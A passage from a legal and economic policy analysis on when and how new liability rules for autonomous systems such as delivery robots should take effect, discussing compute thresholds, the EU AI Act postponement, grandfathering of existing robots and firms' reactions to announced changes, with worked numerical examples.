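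Even with a bigger sample, a developer that wants to delay the rule can keep the rate high by telling staff to stop robots for no reason. The regulator would have to review a sample of the stops and count only those that prevented a problem. As with the planted consent requests, most of the cost of using the trigger comes from checking the data behind it.

### Training compute, a measure that technology can overtake

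Several AI laws already use a measured trigger, the number of calculations used to train a model, which is hard to dispute afterwards. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models and the Future of Life Institute's model legislation also use 10²⁶.

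Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the number needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, an eighth of the threshold that legislators set to catch it. Developers can also improve results while adding little to the training total, by training a small model on the answers of a larger one or letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above a fixed threshold, so it can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

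Legislators can fix this by letting someone update the number. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold, and the California law requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act seem to have left the 10²⁵ figure alone, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) doesn't list it among the main changes. But a measured trigger that needs updating depends partly on an official's decision, so it carries the same risk that the official does nothing.

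Compute also doesn't track autonomy, since the same model can drive the robot in all five settings.

### A quarter of the fleet

Abraham and Rabin (2018), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose changing the liability rules when 25% of all vehicles registered in the United States are at SAE Level 4 or 5. Until then, existing negligence and product liability rules would continue. After that, manufacturers would pay into a national fund, created by Congress, to compensate people injured by these vehicles. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, but they would lose the right to sue the manufacturer. The fund wouldn't cover injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update.

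Abraham and Rabin want the scheme to start once the share is substantial, and they describe the 25% threshold as neither arbitrary nor "set in stone". They leave out Level 3 because a court would have to decide in each case whether the car or the driver caused the accident, which they think would cost more than it is worth.

Adoption could take decades to reach the 25% trigger. One forecast that Abraham and Rabin cite gives a conservative estimate of 24.8% by 2045 and an optimistic one of 87.2%. In July 2026, vehicles that needed little or no attention from a driver were still mostly limited to particular services in a few American cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The United States has roughly 280 million registered vehicles, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle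 were Level 4 from tomorrow, reaching 25% would take more than four years.

Counting registered vehicles also understates how much automated driving there is. If a robotaxi covers five times as many miles as a private car, robotaxis will drive a quarter of all miles when they make up 6.25% of vehicles. Miles would be a better measure, because accidents depend on how much vehicles are driven.

A market-share trigger makes sense for the fund itself, which has fixed running costs and needs enough manufacturers to share them. It makes much less sense for deciding who should pay. The passenger in the first driverless car has no more control over it than the passenger in the 70-millionth, so the case for making the manufacturer responsible is as strong on the first day as it will be at a 25% market share.

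Manufacturers could influence the count by how they classify their cars, for instance by calling a car Level 3. Abraham and Rabin concede that the SAE levels aren't fully objective and consider letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles for the first five or ten years. They decide against this for now because a manufacturer facing many lawsuits over a design might join the scheme to save on legal costs instead of fixing the design.

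### How the EU chose a date

The EU considered a combination of triggers for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, then settled on fixed dates. These rules are safety duties covering matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, but legislators face the same timing problem with liability. The rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and border control, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

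By 2025, standards organisations were behind schedule on the standards that would show firms how to comply, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would check them. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed that November, therefore tied the start of the rules to a Commission decision that enough support was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after that decision and to products 12 months after it. Without a decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission did no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

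The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, kept the Commission's two latest possible start dates and dropped the possibility of an earlier start. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, justifies the delay on the grounds that standards and authorities were not ready in time, which threatened to make the rules ineffective and much more expensive to follow. The two members who steered the proposal through the European Parliament wrote that they had replaced the Commission's mechanism with fixed dates for the sake of "legal certainty and predictability". One of them, Arba Kokalari, asked for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

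National governments had similar worries. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which covers 21 member states, Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty and Denmark welcomed definite deadlines. Parliament and the Council both proposed fixed deadlines before their negotiations began, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

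The lawmakers gave up little by choosing fixed dates. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, so even if the Commission had decided immediately, the rules for stand-alone systems could not have started before late January 2027, about ten months before the fixed date. The rules for products could have started at most about a year early. With so many standards unfinished, the time gained would probably have been much smaller.

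However, a fixed date doesn't ensure that the standards will be ready. Denmark wanted the Commission's guidance to be ready at least six months before the rules apply, but the final regulation only calls for the Commission's support to be in place "in due time". According to Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus*, it is unclear what will happen if the standards are late again, although the Commission can issue its own specifications as a fallback.

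For machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, the change depends on an official's decision as well as a date. The lawmakers moved these products out of the main high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, robot makers will have no new requirements to follow on that date. Even if the Commission is on time, the high-risk rules will mostly exempt systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

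### When firms stop believing the date

Parliament held its final vote on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The old deadline of 2 August 2026 remained law until the postponement took effect, six days before that date. A firm that hurried to meet the deadline may have spent money that a competitor betting on a delay could put off for another 16 months. Finland had warned in February that companies needed to know the dates well before August.

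A firm that expects a postponement has less reason to prepare. Suppose that if the date is postponed, the robot firm saves 300 per robot by waiting, because it avoids redoing early work when the final standards arrive. If the date holds, waiting costs it 700 per robot, because the unready robots must stay off the street for a few weeks. The firm waits if it thinks the chance of postponement is above 70%.

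Suppose also that legislators postpone whenever most firms are unready. If every firm expects the date to hold, they all prepare and legislators have no reason to postpone. If every firm thinks a postponement is 80% likely, none prepares and legislators postpone. The same statute and costs can lead to either outcome, much as a bank can survive or fail depending on what its depositors expect. A first postponement makes the second outcome more likely next time.

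This argument is about incentives, and it is unclear how many European firms held back because they expected a delay. Officially, the 2026 postponement was due to delays with standards and authorities, not to unready firms. But late standards and unready firms are hard to separate, because firms' experts help write the standards. The European Commission (2026) told an EU advisory committee that the postponement must have a clear time limit so that central rules don't remain inapplicable indefinitely. Firms will probably learn more from whether the standards appear on schedule than from this statement.

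A legislature can't stop a later one from changing the date, but it can reduce what firms gain by waiting. One way is to give extensions only to firms that apply early and show what they have done to prepare. This takes staff to judge the applications, and firms will lobby them. Another way is to publish default specifications that apply until the standards are ready, which removes firms' strongest argument for a delay.

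Tougher consequences for unready firms can backfire, because legislators are more likely to postpone a change that would take robots off the pavements than one that imposes a modest cost. A milder start does deter less if the chance of postponement stays the same. If being unready costs 350 per robot instead of 700, firms wait once they put that chance above 54%. Strict liability has an advantage over licences and certificates because a firm that isn't ready for it can keep its robots running and pay for more of the harm they cause. Legislators therefore don't face a sudden shutdown, unless the law also requires insurance that nobody sells.

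### Combining triggers

Each trigger fails in its own way, so a statute can use one to limit the errors of another. Suppose a legislature passes the observer-level rule for delivery robots in 2027. The statute could put the rule into effect when a measured trigger is met, or on a fixed date if the trigger hasn't been met by then, and name one official to confirm the measurement.

The measured condition could be that staff have to stop robots at fewer than one crossing in 1,000 for two successive quarters, based on all firms' logs of at least 100,000 crossings. The rule would then begin 12 months after the official confirms the result. If the condition were met in the first two quarters of 2028 and the official confirmed this by the end of July, the rule would start on 1 August 2029. If the condition were never met, the rule would start on 1 January 2031 anyway. The 12 months would give firms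 time to train staff and buy insurance, but also to rush robots out under the old rule.

The official should be a named person, such as the head of the road safety regulator, and should decide only whether a published rate is below a published line. Outsiders can predict that much more easily than whether support for firms is "adequate", the test that the Commission's 2025 mechanism would have used. If the official publishes no figure for two quarters in a row, the law should treat the condition as met. It should also treat the condition as met for any firm that withholds its logs, since firms could otherwise delay the rule by withholding them.

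Once the rule takes effect, it should stay in force even if the rate rises above the line again. Otherwise two people injured in the same way a few months apart could have different claims.

Legislators should review the rule, for example two years after it starts, but it should continue unless they vote to change it. A sunset clause ends a rule unless legislators vote to renew it, so a busy legislature can let the rule end by accident, as Congress did when it twice let the Price-Anderson Act lapse. Postponing a scheduled date should also require a vote, held at least six months before that date, that sets a specific new one. A later legislature could ignore that requirement, but it would have to do so openly.

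The main objection to this design is that firms would have to plan for a start anywhere between August 2029 and January 2031. The same objection led EU lawmakers to choose fixed dates. With 500 robots at observer level, starting 17 months sooner would let victims recover about 2 million more, mostly as a transfer from the firm. If the rule also led the firm to fit the extra sensor, which costs 300 per robot a year and prevents 500 of harm, society would gain about 140,000. A measured trigger is therefore worth its complications when the technology could arrive several years before the latest date, but a fixed date is better if the trigger could bring the rule forward by only a few months.

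## Decide what happens to systems already in use

When strict liability for observer-level robots takes effect, some firms will already be running hundreds of them. If the new rule covers those robots too, a firm with 500 of them will pay victims 3,500 a year per robot instead of 700, an increase of 1.4 million a year. Legislators have to decide whether to spare the firm some of that cost, and how much it can change an old robot before the law treats it as a new one.

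### The case against relief

Kaplow argued in a 1986 article that if a new rule is desirable, sparing people from it is usually undesirable. According to Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, the article overturned the conventional wisdom about such protection. Many people nonetheless feel that a firm deserves protection if it followed the law when it bought its robots.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares a change in the law to a flood. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much beside rivers, because someone else bears part of the loss. Similarly, a firm that expects to be spared from future liability rules will buy too many systems that those rules would make unprofitable.

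Suppose an observer-level robot costs 3,000, lasts three years and earns 2,500 a year before accident costs. It causes 3,500 of harm a year, so it creates a net social loss of 6,000 over its life. Strict liability will begin in the robot's second year. If the law will exempt existing robots, the firm buys the robot because it will make a profit of 2,400 after paying victims 2,100 over the three years. If the law won't exempt them, the firm would earn 1,800 in the first year after paying victims, then stop using the robot because running it would lose 1,000 a year. The firm doesn't buy the robot because it wouldn't recover the purchase price.

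Kaplow also argues that the risk of legal change need not deter firms from good investments, even without government relief. A large company spreads the risk across many shareholders, each with a small stake alongside other investments. Other firms can buy insurance, and an insurer can charge more for riskier investments. Government relief is free to the firm, so it distorts the firm's choices more than insurance does.

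Kaplow also rejects the argument that firms should get relief because they relied on the old law. If legislators never gave relief, no firm could reasonably count on it, so what firms expect can't settle what legislators should do.

All of this assumes that the new rule is a good one and that firms know in advance how legislators will treat existing investments. Relief from a bad rule can do some good. Under the single step described earlier, a firm that lost its exemption would put its approvers back, and society would be 2,500 a year worse off for each robot. It would be better to fix the step, but an exemption limits the damage until then.

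Adler has a more philosophical doubt. Applying a rule to past conduct makes some people pay and saves others from injury, and it may be impossible to say whether this is better overall than not applying it. If so, a planner who cares only about total welfare could just as well choose at random. This worry seems less serious for delivery robots than for wilderness protection, because courts already put a price on most of the losses robots cause.

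### When an old robot is not worth changing

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that exemptions from new rules are often sensible. For example, a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago already removes much of its pollution, and it would have to pay full price for a newer scrubber that removes a little more.

Suppose engineers develop a backup brake for delivery robots. Fitting one to an old robot costs 2,000, because a mechanic has to take the robot apart, but prevents only 1,200 of harm over the robot's remaining life. Building one into a new robot costs 800 and prevents at least as much harm. A law that required the brake on every robot would make the owner of 500 old ones spend 1 million to prevent 600,000 of harm. The best requirement therefore covers only new robots.

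If officials can't tell old robots from new ones, they must apply the same rule to both. Requiring the brake gains 400 for each new robot and loses 800 for each retrofitted one, so with 500 old robots the requirement is worthwhile only once there are more than 1,000 new ones. Shavell thinks this partly explains why laws change less often than technology does.

Whether a retrofit is worth doing depends on what else the owner would have to spend. If it saves 900 of upkeep on the old brakes, its net cost is only 1,100 and it is worth doing. It is also worth doing if the robot is already taken apart for a new battery and the mechanic can add the brake for 1,100. This is why many laws end an exemption when the owner makes a major change.

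Shavell's argument applies only to precautions that last, such as a robot's brakes. Driving speed and the frequency of inspections can change at any time at no extra cost, so there is no reason to exempt anyone from new rules about them. A robot's autonomy setting can also change at any time. The argument therefore doesn't support letting a firm keep its old robots at observer level, or keep forty of them on each supervisor's screen, just because it has always done so.

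Software falls in between. A developer can copy a safety update to old robots for almost nothing, but must first adapt it to their hardware and test it. If adapting and testing cost 300,000 and the update prevents 1,200 of harm per robot, the update is worth making for any fleet of more than 250. Exemptions are therefore harder to justify for a popular AI product than for a power station, where each upgrade means new construction.

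### Why strict liability needs no exemption

The brake example is about a legal requirement, whereas strict liability leaves the firm to decide whether to fit the brake. The retrofit would cost 2,000 and save 1,200 in payments, so the firm leaves its old robots alone. It builds the brake into new robots because doing so costs only 800. Both choices are right, and legislators don't need to know any of these figures.

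Shavell reaches the same conclusion as Kaplow about strict liability, arguing that exempting anyone from it would weaken their reason to take care. Suppose a different retrofit costs 700 and prevents 1,200 of harm. A strictly liable firm would make the retrofit. If old robots stay under a fault rule where victims recover 20%, the retrofit saves the firm only 240, so the firm won't make it unless it expects a court to find it careless for not doing so. Without the retrofit, society loses 500 per robot. Shavell attributes the apparent dispute to earlier writers' failure to distinguish liability from mandatory standards.

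Liability based on carelessness needs no special clause either, because courts tend to make allowances for older equipment. Shavell describes a refinery that exploded while using a five-year-old safety device, after a cheaper and slightly better one came on the market last year. A court would probably not call the owner careless for keeping the old device, but it would if the owner had built the refinery last year and chosen the worse one. If the grocer is liable only for careless supervision, a court can make the same allowance for an old control room.

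Shavell's case for exemptions does apply to the safety duties that come with a liability rule. A number plate is cheap enough to require on every robot, but a secure recorder for the log might cost 100 in a new robot and 1,500 in an old one. If the recorder's benefit is worth 900, the law should require it in new robots and exempt old ones. Courts then shouldn't presume the worst when an exempt robot has no log.

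One difficulty with applying strict liability to old robots is that some developers no longer control them. A developer who still leases its robots can raise the price, update them or take them back. A developer who sold them outright three years ago can do none of this if they no longer connect to its servers. Making that developer pay 2,800 more per robot each year would compensate victims but wouldn't prevent any accidents. Exempting it makes some sense, provided that someone else compensates the victims. The exemption shouldn't cover a developer who can still change the robot's software remotely, since that developer has kept most of its power to prevent accidents.

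### Whether firms can insure against a new law

Kaplow's argument about risk is weaker if nobody sells insurance against legal change. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, searched insurers' product lists, textbooks and treatises, asked specialists, and found that such insurance is mostly unavailable. The most likely reason is that a new law affects everyone at once. An insurer that sells 1 billion dollars of cover against car theft, with a 1% yearly risk per car, can keep about 12 million in reserve and almost certainly pay every claim. To sell the same amount of cover against a new law with a 1% chance of passing, it needs the full billion in reserve. If holding reserves costs 4% a year, the insurer must pay 40 million on top of 10 million in expected claims, so premiums would have to be five times the expected claims.

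Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, instead attribute the gap in insurance against legal change to the difficulty of pricing such cover, since insurers can't easily estimate the chance that a legislature will act. Shavell doubts this because insurers cover many risks that they can only guess at, including harm to the film star Betty Grable's legs. He admits that correlated losses don't fully explain the gap either, since insurers could in principle spread the risk through reinsurance.

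Liability rules are a partial exception. An ordinary liability policy covers a doctor even if courts have just made malpractice claims easier to win. Insurers can offer this because only the few customers who cause harm make claims. But the policy doesn't pay for extra precautions, and the insurer can raise the premium or exclude the new risk at renewal. The AI exclusions that American insurers introduced in 2025 and 2026 remove much of this protection for AI developers.

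Shavell concludes that when people can't insure against legal change, legislators should soften it. If an injurer pays slightly less than the full harm, its precautions barely change, but it bears less risk. The firm in the earlier example would still buy the extra sensor if it paid 90% of the harm, and its expected payments would fall from 3,000 to 2,700.

The argument for softer rules is less persuasive for robots than in Shavell's model, where victims are paid in advance to make up for their loss. Pedestrians get no such payment, and a broken hip is a bigger risk for a pedestrian than a higher insurance premium is for most companies. Shavell also sees essentially no reason to soften a modest change for publicly traded firms, which include many large AI developers. A start-up with 40 robots and two owners has a better claim to relief because it would pay an extra 112,000 a year, but taxpayers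 are better placed than victims to fund it.

### Three start clauses

A start clause can refer to the date of sale, the date of the accident or the date of the lawsuit, and laws differ on which they use.

The EU's revised product liability directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so two robots from the same production line can fall under different laws if the developer sells one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. The difference matters to victims because the new directive expressly treats software as a product, lets courts order disclosure of evidence, and lets them presume a defect in some cases where proof is excessively difficult. Under the 1985 directive, a victim's rights expire ten years after the product reaches the market, so courts will apply both laws until at least late 2036.

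The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) goes much further. It would apply to any lawsuit filed on the day it is enacted or later, even if the harm happened earlier. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. If a robot injured someone in 2025 and the bill became law in 2027, the victim could still sue under it, although neither the developer nor the grocer could do anything by then to prevent the accident.

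Kaplow's theory partly supports this. If a product was always dangerous and officials only learned of it later, a firm that expects to be liable for past harm too will investigate earlier and sell less in the meantime. If the danger comes from changed circumstances, such as interference with a technology that didn't exist when the product was made, the new rule should apply only from the time the harm begins. A robot that breaks hips fits the first case. But firms would have taken these precautions only if they expected liability for past accidents, and it is doubtful that many did before the bill was introduced.

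The bill is also less retroactive than its start clause suggests. A victim who claims a design was faulty usually has to prove that, at the time of sale, a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A robot sold in 2025 with the best brakes then available therefore isn't defective merely because better ones existed by 2027. A rule that made developers pay for all harm would have no such limit. If it applied to past accidents, it would multiply payouts by insurers that had set their premiums under the old rule, and insurers would be more likely to exclude AI from coverage afterwards.

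Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, which concerns safety duties rather than compensation, exempts high-risk systems already on the market at a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, it also proposed moving the cut-off to the day they begin to apply. This affects every stand-alone system first sold in the 16 months before the new start date of 2 December 2027. Under the original cut-off, a hiring tool first sold in March 2027 would have to comply that December. If the cut-off moves with the rules, the tool is exempt until its developer significantly redesigns it.

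A recital in the Commission's proposal would have extended the exemption to later copies. A developer that had sold one unit before the cut-off could keep selling units of the same type and model under the exemption, as long as the design stayed the same. The number of exempt units could then grow for years. Shavell's argument about retrofits doesn't justify this, because a developer can build new copies to the new rules from the start.

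The table shows how each clause would treat a delivery robot if the new rule started on 1 January 2028. The last column adds a fourth option, a clause based on the date of the accident.

| Robot and accident | Sale date (EU directive) | Date of lawsuit (AI LEAD Act) | Design change (AI Act, as the Commission proposed) | Date of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold 2026, accident 2027, lawsuit 2028 | Old rule | New rule | Old rule | Old rule |
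| Sold 2026, accident 2029 | Old rule | New rule | Old rule | New rule |
| Sold 2026, major redesign 2028, accident 2029 | New rule | New rule | New rule | New rule |
| Identical copy sold 2028, accident 2029 | New rule | New rule | Old rule | New rule |

A strict liability rule is best applied by accident date, so that it covers every accident after the rule's start date. Everyone who runs a robot after that date then has the same reason to take care, and two people injured on the same day have the same claim. If the 500 old robots run for another three years, a clause based on the sale date would leave their victims with 4.2 million of harm that the firm would have to pay for under a clause based on the accident date. The rule also excludes earlier accidents, which nobody can now prevent and for which there may be no reliable log.

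A rule that depends on the session's autonomy level also needs this kind of clause because the level can change after the sale. A firm might buy a robot in 2026 to run at approver level and switch it to observer level in 2029. A clause based on the sale date would leave the robot under the old rule, even though the firm chose the riskier arrangement after the law had changed.

### Updates that turn an old system into a new one

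If old systems are exempt, the law has to define when a changed system loses its exemption. The usual test in product law is whether the product has been substantially modified.

Under the EU directive, a modification is substantial if product safety rules class it as substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also makes the product riskier or changes the kind of danger. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it back on the market or into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. According to a recital, if a software update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly marketed when the change happens.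 A large update in 2027 could therefore bring a robot sold in 2025 under the new directive.

The AI LEAD Act uses the term more narrowly, to mean a deployer's deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. A deployer who makes such a change becomes liable as a developer. The original developer escapes strict liability for a defect only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm.

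A grocer who uses a menu to switch a robot from approver to observer has probably not modified it in this sense, because the developer supplied the menu, but a grocer who rewrites the code to suppress consent requests probably has. This distinction makes sense where the developer offers the observer setting openly, but drafters who copy the definition still need a separate rule for customers who switch settings on dangerous nights.

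Exemptions can also give developers a reason to withhold updates. Suppose an old observer-level robot is exempt from strict liability, and an update would cut its expected harm from 3,500 to 2,500 a year. If the update counts as a substantial modification, the robot comes under strict liability and the firm's expected payments rise from 700 to 2,500 a year. The firm therefore keeps the old software, and 1,000 a year of preventable harm continues. Releasing an update would save the firm money only if it prevented more than 2,800 of harm a year.

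The AI LEAD Act's definition excludes changes that only reduce a risk, and an exemption for old systems should do the same. This exclusion works for simple repairs but not for many useful updates, such as better obstacle detection that also lets a robot travel faster through crowds. To use the exclusion, a developer would have to separate the safety improvement from the new feature, which may be impossible if both come from retraining the same model. The developer might also withhold the feature, and customers would lose something they would have paid for.

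The EU directive addresses withheld updates more directly, because a manufacturer that still controls its product can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety. But the directive covers only products sold after its cut-off date. It excludes a robot sold a month before that date, even though the robot's developer may have a stronger reason than the developer of a newer one to leave it unchanged.

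For a liability rule based on autonomy, the simplest test is whether a change lets the robot do more without a person. An update that removes consent requests or adds an observer setting should end an exemption, but one that shortens the braking distance shouldn't. Drafters should compare each version with the version in use on the cut-off date, so that many small changes count together.

### Old coal plants

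The best-known exemption for old equipment is in American air pollution law. Power plants built before 1970 don't have to meet the standards that the Clean Air Act sets for newer ones. They can lose this exemption under the New Source Review programme, but only if the owner makes a major modification that significantly increases emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count. In 2008, Shavell reported that many of the old plants were still running, most of them on coal, and that they produced most of the air pollution from power generation.

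Shavell thinks some exemption for old plants made sense, because new pollution controls are expensive and the plants already had some. The mistake was to give the exemption no end date. An old plant costs more to maintain each year and pollution controls keep improving, so the case for exempting it weakens with time. By contrast, a permanent exemption does little harm when a new zoning rule requires houses to stand 50 feet from the road, because a house already built at 30 feet never becomes cheaper to move.

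Shavell also criticises the test that decides when a plant loses its exemption. An owner who rebuilds part of a plant without increasing emissions keeps the exemption, even if the rebuilding was the cheapest time to install modern controls. Officials and companies have spent years in court over which work counts as routine. One rule would have treated replacing parts as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the price of a comparable new unit, but a federal court struck it down in 2006.

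In theory, owners will cut back on improvements to stay exempt, and some will spend exactly up to the limit, which is another case of bunching. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that when the government enforced New Source Review more strictly, investment fell at the plants most exposed to it. This suggests that the threat of losing an exemption can discourage upgrades, though the study detected no effect on emissions.

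Delivery robots wear out in a few years, so an exemption for individual robots would mostly end on its own, even without an expiry date. Software is more like the coal plants, because a developer can run the same exempt system for decades by moving it to new computers, as many banks and public authorities do with old programs.

### Old aircraft

The American law on small aircraft is closer to a liability rule. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally bars claims against the manufacturer for accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) tested how liability affects safety by comparing planes on either side of this cut-off.

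Plane accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Pilots and owners seem to have taken more care because they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer. Manufacturers had already designed and sold these planes, so they could do less to make them safer.

This is evidence that moving liability from a manufacturer to a user can reduce accidents. It applies best to robots at operator or collaborator level, where the user, like a pilot, has much of the control. It is of little use for the observer level, where the user has few ways to prevent an accident and the developer can still change the software. The victims also differ, because a pilot can reduce the risk by not flying at night, while a pedestrian can do little to avoid being hurt by a robot. The Act makes this distinction by still letting people on the ground sue the manufacturer of an old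 plane.

Under the Act, a replacement part starts its own 18-year period, and the rest of the plane keeps its original one. A manufacturer that supplies a better fuel pump takes on new liability for the pump but not for the wings, so it has less reason to withhold the part.

Legislators could treat software updates similarly, by applying the new rule only to harm that the update causes. This would work for a separate program that controls the brakes. It would be much harder for a retrained model, because no one can tell which part of its behaviour is new. For those systems, ending the exemption on a fixed date would be simpler.

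### Four ways to treat existing robots

Legislators can apply the new rule to old robots in full, phase it in, exempt old robots until a set date, or apply it in full and compensate the firm. To compare these options, suppose an observer-level robot has three years left to run when strict liability begins. The extra sensor costs 300 a year and cuts expected harm from 3,500 to 3,000. The phase-in makes the firm pay 40% of the harm in the first year, 70% in the second and 100% in the third. All the figures are totals per robot over three years.

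| Treatment of old robots | Extra cost to firm | Harm victims bear | Cost to taxpayers | Years with the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full application | 7,800 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Phase-in (40%, 70%, 100%) | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Exemption with a one-year sunset | 5,200 | 2,800 | 0 | 2 |
| Permanent exemption | 0 | 8,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Full application with compensation | 0 | 0 | 7,800 | 3 |

Kaplow finds that, for the same amount of relief, compensation does the least damage, followed by exemptions for existing investments. Phase-ins and delays are worse when they also spare new investments, but the ones considered here cover only old ones. Compensation leaves the new rule fully in force. So that firms still have a reason to prevent accidents, the government has to pay a fixed sum per robot, whatever accidents the robot later causes. It also has to pay only for robots owned before the announcement,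 or firms will buy more to collect the money. Even then, firms that expect compensation next time will give too little thought to the next change in the law when they invest.

Compensation for the 500 robots would cost 3.9 million, and it would be hard to explain to voters why the public should pay a company because its victims can now recover their losses. Compensation could still be justified for a small developer that would otherwise close, especially if its robots do more good than harm.

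A phase-in and a short exemption look similar in the table, but a phase-in can do better if it starts high enough. The firm buys the sensor as soon as it has to pay more than 60% of the harm, so a phase-in that started at 65% would lead it to fit the sensor on the first day. Kaplow argues more generally that the last part of a reform usually does the least good, so putting most of it into effect at once is better than delaying all of it.

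The rules should apply in full from the start date to large developers that still control their robots, since the notice period already gives them time to prepare. A short phase-in starting above 60% is reasonable for small firms. Exemptions should cover only costly hardware requirements and robots that the developer can no longer reach, and they should end on a fixed date.

### Who should grant the relief

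Firms have a strong reason to lobby for relief, and their success depends partly on which institution grants it. Masur and Nash divide the decision into three steps: whether to give relief, what form it should take, and who should receive it. The first is a question of values, so it usually belongs to the legislature. The other two are more technical, and Masur and Nash would often leave them to an independent agency, which is less exposed to lobbying than the legislature.

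They suggest a single agency for many areas of law, because the same problems recur across them. Environmental, land use and disability law all need rules for when a change to an old structure is large enough to end its exemption. American disability rules, for example, treat the cost of an accessible route to a renovated area as disproportionate if it exceeds 20% of the cost of the renovation. An agency that handled such questions regularly could become good at setting workable thresholds.

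Splitting the decision takes time and coordination. It also fails when an industry is strong enough to block the new law, because the industry will insist that the statute include its relief before it drops its opposition. Masur and Nash doubt that Congress has the right incentives to give up the power to grant relief.

A general agency would probably be less useful for AI than its supporters hope. Deciding whether a retrained model now acts with less supervision takes people who can read its logs and test it, and experience with wheelchair ramps doesn't help much. The body that already checks autonomy levels is a better choice. A developer could describe a planned update to it and ask whether the update would end the exemption. The answer should bind courts unless the developer left out something important. If the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, a safety update should count as minor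 and leave the exemption in place, so that a delay doesn't stop developers from fixing faulty brakes on older robots.

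## Predict and limit reactions to an announced change

Legislators usually announce a new liability rule months or years before it starts, and firms use that time to change their plans. An agency can decide whether an update to an old robot ends its exemption from the new rule, but it can't stop a developer from rushing a new robot into use the week before the cut-off date. Whether a developer gains by rushing depends on the terms of the exemption, so legislators should work out the likely reactions before they publish anything.

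| Reaction | What makes it pay | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a system early | An exemption for systems already in use | Developers cut their tests short before the cut-off date |
| Delaying until the rule is clear | Unsettled requirements for parts that are expensive to change later | Developers hold back finished products |
| Stockpiling | An exemption that depends on the date of sale | Sales jump before the date and slump after it |
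| Enlarging an activity | An exemption that grows with past activity | Firms run robots that have no work |
| Preparing early | A rule that will also cover existing systems | Accidents fall before the rule starts |

Only early preparation is plainly useful, and Kaplow's case against relief depends on it.

### A robot released before its tests end

Suppose a developer that runs its own robots will finish testing a new model a month after strict liability begins, and the law exempts robots already in use. Each robot will run at observer level for four years. A fully tested robot causes 3,500 of harm a year. One released before the tests end causes 5,000, because nobody has found the remaining faults. Exempt robots stay under the fault rule, where victims recover 20% of their losses.

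With a four-year exemption, the developer saves 2,800 a year on the harm that even a tested robot would cause, or 11,200 in total. It pays for 20% of the 6,000 of added harm, or 1,200, so it ends up 10,000 ahead and rushes. Victims recover only that 1,200 and bear the other 4,800 of added harm.

| Length of exemption | Developer pays if it waits | Developer pays if it rushes | Gain from rushing |
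|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 20,000 | −6,000 |
| One year | 14,000 | 16,000 | −2,000 |
| Two years | 14,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Four years | 14,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

For an exemption of T years, the gain from rushing is 4,000 × T − 6,000, so rushing pays once the exemption lasts more than 18 months.

These figures assume that the robot earns the same and runs for four years either way, that the faults stay in it throughout, and that the developer can pay every claim. They also assume that courts don't treat early release as careless. Even if they did, and made the developer pay for all of the added harm, a four-year exemption would still leave it 5,200 better off (11,200 − 6,000).

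The assumption about faults matters more. If the developer finishes its tests after release and sends out a repair at the end of the first year, rushing adds only 1,500 of harm. Rushing then pays even with a one-year exemption, because it saves the developer 2,800 and costs it 300. Only an exemption shorter than about four and a half months would deter it. Legislators who shorten an exemption to prevent a rush therefore need to know how quickly developers can repair faults in the field. Quick repairs reduce the harm per robot from rushed software, but they also make rushing harder to deter.

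### Waiting until the rule is clear

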